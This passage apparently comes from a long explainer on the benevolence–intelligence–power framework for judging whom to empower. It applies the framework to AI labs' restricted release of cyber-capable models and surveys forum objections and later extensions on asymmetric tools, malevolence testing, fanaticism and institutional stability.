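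Anthropic kept the arrangement for the November versions and widened access to Mythos, the less restricted one. Organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Later that month, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announced access for verified security teams in the American public sector.

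In BIP terms, Anthropic gives everyone the abilities it considers safe for almost anyone to have, and screens the actors who want the rest. This resembles the advice that a military might safely learn about global priorities research but not about biotechnology. But the screening checks for something narrower than benevolence, since a government security team can be who it says it is and have a legitimate job to do while caring only about its own country. Whether that is good enough depends on what the team can do with the model, because a tool that finds software flaws helps people both repair and exploit them. A full check would also include Anthropic itself, which gains money and influence from both versions.

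The Chinese company Moonshot faced a different problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it was preparing an open-weight release. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machines, and *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) notes that nobody can recall it afterwards. Because Moonshot could not choose who would use the model, it changed how the model was trained. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model's hacking ability had grown as a by-product of broad training, partly from security material in the general data and partly from security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

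It then tested the effect of the cuts by giving the model a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model had to use the flaw to run code of its own choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore undid about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and a malicious user still gets a far better hacking tool than before.

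Moonshot gave several reasons for releasing K3.1 Pro anyway. It did not want open models to advance the frontier of AI hacking ability, and K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Open access also helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and Moonshot thinks the ability should spread gradually. But the makers of closed models can block requests and ban users, so an attacker may not be able to use all of those models' ability. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test by Moonshot's count, is therefore a better comparison. If attackers can already download a slightly stronger model, K3.1 Pro adds less to their power than you would expect from its score alone.

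BIP gives some reason to prefer Anthropic's arrangement for dangerous abilities, since screening can keep out at least some hostile actors. But screening also determines who holds power over everyone else. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Will MacAskill, addresses both issues. MacAskill wants to "empower responsible actors" during a period of very rapid AI progress. He thinks the people in charge should be cooperative, thoughtful, humble, morally serious, competent and emotionally stable, and should act for the benefit of all society. Most of these qualities would count as benevolence or intelligence in BIP. Researchers can help by choosing which company to work for, at least until AI automates their jobs, and investors, customers, journalists and voters also have influence.

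MacAskill's main argument for this is that the same decision-makers will affect many problems at once. Suppose that the future goes well only if the world handles five separate challenges correctly. If five independent decision-makers each have a 60% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is about 8%. A single decision-maker with a 50% chance of getting everything right, and otherwise getting everything wrong, does much better on this measure, despite being less reliable on each challenge. (The numbers are invented, but MacAskill draws the same counterintuitive conclusion.)

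MacAskill gives several reasons not to treat this as an argument for handing control to whoever seems best. People who try to gain more influence for their own values provoke opposition, and they may be wrong about who is responsible, especially if they have judged themselves to be. They may also behave worse with power than they expect to, a problem of value stability that the next section covers. MacAskill therefore favours empowering other people rather than oneself, building systems that distribute power, and gaining influence in ways that depend on being right, such as public argument.

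The essay also warns that a small group could use AI to seize a state, for instance through exclusive access to powerful abilities in strategy, cyberwarfare or weapons development. Its remedies include AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help with coups, several suppliers for military AI, and oversight by more than one branch of government. By that standard, it matters how many independent groups can pass Anthropic's verification, as well as how strict the checks are. A version of Mythos reserved for one government and its suppliers would be harder for criminals to misuse, but it would give that government an advantage that outsiders could not easily check.

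## Objections, replies and later extensions

The BIP post had a friendly but modest reception. As of August 2026, its forum score, a weighted count of readers' votes, was 82, and seven people besides Aird had commented. None rejected the framework, but several pointed to something it leaves out or handles awkwardly. In a note added in December 2020, Aird wrote that Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had produced the quantitative version of ITN, had been developing somewhat similar ideas. Cotton-Barratt described them in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in February 2020, five months before the BIP post came out, so the two lines of work seem to be independent.

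### Tools that favour good aims

In the most upvoted comment under Aird and Shovelain's post, the researcher Carl Shulman was uneasy about the word "power" because people tend to use it for a flexible ability to pursue any goal, while many resources help some goals much more than others. For example, norms of reproducible science bring prestige to scientists who get real results, but make it harder to use that prestige to promote pseudoscience. Democracy gives power to people who can win elections, but limits them to what voters will accept. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, may gain a lot of influence over donors, but it couldn't persuade most of them to fund a charity that had failed in large randomised trials.

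Shulman thinks altruists should give special weight to *asymmetric tools*, which favour correct views, such as science, debate and betting. Schubert added that you can build structures and norms that specifically help people do good, whoever they are, either instead of or as well as giving flexible power to people who seem good and wise.

The toy model shows why this is attractive. The foundation that couldn't tell an able altruist from an able hostile actor needed to be about 42% sure that the recipient was the altruist before making the grant. If it instead offers a tool that would give the altruist one unit of power but the hostile actor only a fifth of a unit, it needs to be only about 13% sure. A sufficiently asymmetric tool makes the hardest part of using BIP, judging people correctly, much less important.

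Aird agreed with Shulman but replied that the definitions technically cover the point already. Because an actor's power depends on its plans, a tool that suits good plans gives more power to good actors. Aird still thought the post had underplayed this, added two footnotes about it, and moved a remark about different kinds of power into the main text. Aird conceded that a framework for assessing the tool itself, instead of the people who receive it, may often be better.

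The concession is more convincing than the defence, because you can't say how much power a tool gives each actor until you work out which plans it helps, and doing that answers Shulman's question without BIP. BIP also defines power relative to an actor's current plan. Two scientists might be equally able to promote a sound theory, one because of a reputation for reproducible work and the other because of a large fortune. BIP would give them the same score for power, but if both later came to believe a quack theory, the fortune would be just as useful for promoting it and the reputation much less so.

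Asymmetric tools also have limits. Elections reward what present voters like, and future generations can't vote, so democracy favours popular aims more reliably than aims that are benevolent in the BIP sense. Betting rewards accuracy only on questions that can be settled in time to pay the winner, which rules out most questions about the distant future.

### Ideas that spread

Another commenter, Halffull, tried the framework on some personal projects and felt half of it was missing. Halffull wanted to ask how easily people could use an idea for good compared with harm, how likely it was to pass from a benevolent actor to a malevolent one, and how well the first group to hear it would contain it.

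Aird translated these questions into BIP terms. An idea that spreads easily is hard to share only with benevolent people, so sharing it will probably strengthen malevolent people too. But Aird admitted that research on information hazards, which are harms that can follow from spreading true information, might be a better starting point for actions that work mainly through ideas. Aird thought combining that research with BIP could be useful.

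Without such an addition, a user of the framework could check the wrong people. For example, a lecturer might screen twenty students before teaching them a risky laboratory technique, and all of them might be trustworthy. But if one student posts the lecture notes online, anyone who finds them can learn the technique too.

School lessons are an extreme case, because they are meant to reach almost everybody. BIP came up in a later forum debate about teaching philosophy in schools, where the worry is that lessons in critical thinking would also improve the thinking of a few pupils with bad values. Aird agreed with how the framework had been applied there, but pointed out that the post never says how much benevolence is enough. BIP is compatible with the view that better thinking in 99.99% of pupils outweighs the slight harm from better thinking in the other 0.01%.

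On those figures there are 9,999 ordinary pupils for each dangerous one. The lessons would do net harm only if the damage from improving the dangerous pupil were more than 9,999 times the good from improving an average one. A future dictator might do that much damage, but most cruel children never get near such a position. Aird concluded that BIP gives extra reason to favour programmes that also increase empathy or widen the range of beings that pupils care about.

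### Incentives

Edo Arad suggested treating an actor's incentives as part of its benevolence. Funders pay academics to produce broadly useful knowledge, so an academic may do good work without being unusually altruistic. Arad added that outside incentives might be stronger than morality, especially in large organisations.

Aird liked the suggestion and tried to fit it into the framework, arguing that somebody who follows incentives acts as if they believed they *should* follow them, which is a bit like putting self-interest ahead of altruism. Aird admitted that this was not "a super clean fit". Willpower was similarly hard to classify. It helps a person carry out plans, so it looks like power, but it also affects which of their values they live by, so it could count as benevolence.

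The fit is poor because incentives usually belong to a job and not to the person doing it. Suppose a government replaces a selfish regulator with an altruistic one, but the agency's budget still depends on pleasing the industry it regulates. The new regulator and their successors will face the same pressure. Changing how the agency gets its money could improve the behaviour of everyone who ever holds the post, whatever their private values. A funder who uses BIP to look only at people's beliefs could easily miss this option, even though it may be cheaper than repeatedly finding altruistic regulators.

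### How hard it is to change each trait

Marisa Jurczyk doubted that anyone can easily raise benevolence, and that question is still open. Jurczyk also guessed, with little confidence, that intelligence is somewhat easier to raise than power. Aird suspected that researchers had done little of the work needed to answer such questions, and that nobody had brought together the relevant academic work that did exist. A footnote in the post warns that raising benevolence often involves moral advocacy, and that people disagree about how far this is zero-sum. If two groups campaign for opposite values, much of their effort may cancel out.

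There is a little more evidence about people at the very bottom of the benevolence ranking. In their Center on Long-Term Risk report on malevolent actors, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann find that traits such as psychopathy and sadism seem fairly stable over a lifetime and partly genetic. They know of no established treatment. Nobody currently knows how to make these people more benevolent, which is the improvement BIP ranks as safest, so the practical options are to limit their power or keep them from getting it. This evidence tells us little about whether a typical person can learn to care more about future generations.

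In the forum thread *Factors other than ITN?*, one contributor lists the BIP post among possible extensions of ITN, along with the trajectory model and the paper on leakage, and describes BIP as a way to refine estimates of value. That fits Aird's advice to use BIP and ITN together. If ITN's tractability term covers how hard an actor is to change, BIP does not need to cover which trait is easiest to raise.

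### Actors who hide what they want

Users of the framework still have to judge benevolence, and the people who are most important to identify have the strongest reasons to deceive them. Althaus and Baumann warn that the most dangerous malevolent people may deliberately display the opposite of their real character. Many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries.

Althaus and Baumann propose research into *manipulation-proof* measures of malevolence, which a clever liar can't easily game. Present tests rely mostly on interviews and questionnaires, where lying is easy. Asking former colleagues is better, but a manipulative person may have charmed or bribed them. Brain imaging might one day show whether someone feels pleasure, or no distress, at the sight of others in pain. That would probably take a lot of scientific progress, and researchers would have to develop the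 test on known psychopaths, who may not be representative of those who go undetected.

Even an imperfect test for malevolence could be useful for some positions. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares it to a top-secret security clearance, which involves interviews with former spouses and neighbours and would be intolerable for a routine job. The Center also thinks a trusted test could create common knowledge of who is malevolent. Many people suspected that Hitler and Stalin were malevolent before they took power, but accusing them was dangerous, and without objective evidence others could dismiss the accusation as slander.

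The authors acknowledge that governments might misuse such tests to brand opponents as psychopaths, that judging people by innate traits may be unfair, and that errors are inevitable and could be numerous. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 of 1,000 candidates for senior posts are highly malevolent, and that a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag 9 malevolent candidates and 99 harmless ones, so only about one in twelve of the people flagged would be malevolent. Any test for a rare trait has this problem. A positive result may therefore justify a closer look at somebody who wants to command an army, but it would not justify ending their career.

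A test for malevolence would also leave a gap for BIP, because it would identify only people near the bottom of the ranking. The somewhat nationalistic policymaker whom Aird and Shovelain hesitate to brief on emerging technologies would easily pass it.

### Sincere people who do terrible things

In February 2026 Althaus posted *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on people who combine absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means. It classifies fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800. Fanatical actors account for 69% of the deaths in its data on mass violence, or about 174 million. The classifications involve a lot of judgement, and the leaders of these movements often had malevolent personalities as well. But many followers did horrific things out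 of sincere moral conviction, and some willingly died for the cause.

The history of fanaticism raises a problem for the claim that better values almost never do harm. It can't refute the claim directly, though, because fanatics were not impartial altruists. A Nazi or a Red Guard, however sincere, ranks very low on benevolence, since hating a large part of humanity doesn't fit the goal of a better future.

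But when people's values change, how strongly they hold them can change too. Suppose the anti-nuclear donor, whose campaign is still assumed to be a mistake, at first cares only slightly about future generations and gives the campaign $200 a year. Then a book persuades the donor that future people matter as much as anyone alive, and the donation rises to $20,000. The donor's values have improved by the framework's definition, but the harm has grown a hundredfold.

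Aird and Shovelain could reply that a truly benevolent donor would also work harder to check the plan. That depends on whether the donor is open to being wrong, which moral concern doesn't guarantee. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites research by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues linking stronger moral conviction to less tolerance and cooperation. It also gives Martin Luther King Jr. as an example of strong conviction without fanaticism, since he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence. The safest way to raise benevolence is probably to encourage humility and respect for moral limits alongside concern for others. Someone assessing a passionate applicant could ask what evidence would change their mind and what they would refuse to do for the cause.

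Fanaticism also weakens the case for ranking intelligence above power. Aird and Shovelain expect learning to help misguided people correct their plans, but a fanatic regards doubt as a kind of betrayal. Fanatical regimes have sometimes allowed clear, practical thinking where they needed it, which helped Nazi Germany build the V-2 rocket and the Soviet Union build nuclear weapons. Their scientists learned a great deal, but the regimes did not reconsider their aims. Making such an actor more intelligent may be little safer than making it more powerful.

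### When a good actor may not stay good

The most substantial extension of BIP, Juan Gil's *Key characteristics for evaluating future global governance institutions* (October 2021), deals with change over time. It adapts the framework for what Gil calls *global agents*, which include a possible world government, a weaker body such as the United Nations, a dominant state, and a powerful multinational company. Gil wrote the post as an intern at the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

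Gil keeps benevolence and power, and renames intelligence "competence" because that word more naturally covers things like coordination inside an institution. Two characteristics are new:

- *Stability* is how likely an agent is to keep its values (value stability) and its competence and power (capability stability).
- *Scope* is the share of civilisation under the agent's authority, and how far that authority reaches.

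Gil also suggests ways to judge groups, which Aird and Shovelain had left vague. You can look at an institution's founding documents, at its main decision-makers if it is centralised, or at its voters if it is democratic. None of these is decisive, since an organisation's stated mission may have little to do with what it does. Gil treats incentives as part of competence, whereas Aird had treated them as part of benevolence. Both choices make sense, because an official who cares mainly about promotion has a flaw in their values and also makes the government as a whole worse at reaching its goals.

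The main new result is that it may be bad to strengthen even a benevolent agent if its values could change for the worse. For example, a decent government might build a surveillance system to catch people making biological weapons and use it responsibly for years, but its successors will inherit the system whether or not they share its values.

To illustrate how the danger builds up, suppose the system does 10 units of good per term under benevolent leaders and 60 units of harm per term under hostile ones. Suppose also that at each handover a benevolent government has a 10% chance of giving way to a hostile one, which then uses the system to stay in power permanently.

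| Term | Chance that leaders are still benevolent | Expected effect that term | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 90% | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 81% | −3.3 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 73% | −9.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 66% | −14.1 | −13.3 |

Someone who assessed the present government's benevolence, intelligence and power would approve the system, and would be right for the first two terms. By the fifth term, the expected total is negative, even though the government is still more likely than not to be benevolent. If the founders could make sure that the system shut down after two terms, they would keep the 13 units of expected good. Shulman's asymmetric tools would also help, because a system that works only with a warrant from an independent court is worth less to a hostile successor, at least while the court survives.

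Gil notes that effective surveillance could root out dissent among a government's leaders and so keep its values from changing. Under good leaders, this might lower the 10% risk in the example, but a hostile government could also use surveillance to keep reformers out. Gil therefore suggests reducing the stability of agents that are not benevolent enough, for instance by decentralising power or resisting technologies of mass persuasion. Gil cites the Soviet Union, whose values shifted when new leaders took over, as a case where instability helped end a totalitarian regime.

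Scope matters most when one agent might control everything. In Gil's comparison, a future in which a benevolent agent keeps 5% of civilisation's resources seems vastly better than one in which an agent with worthless goals takes them all. This gives people a reason to protect independent holdouts from a powerful agent they can't reform. It is also a reason to keep some holdouts when the powerful agent seems benevolent now, since its values may change and nobody may be able to create holdouts afterwards.
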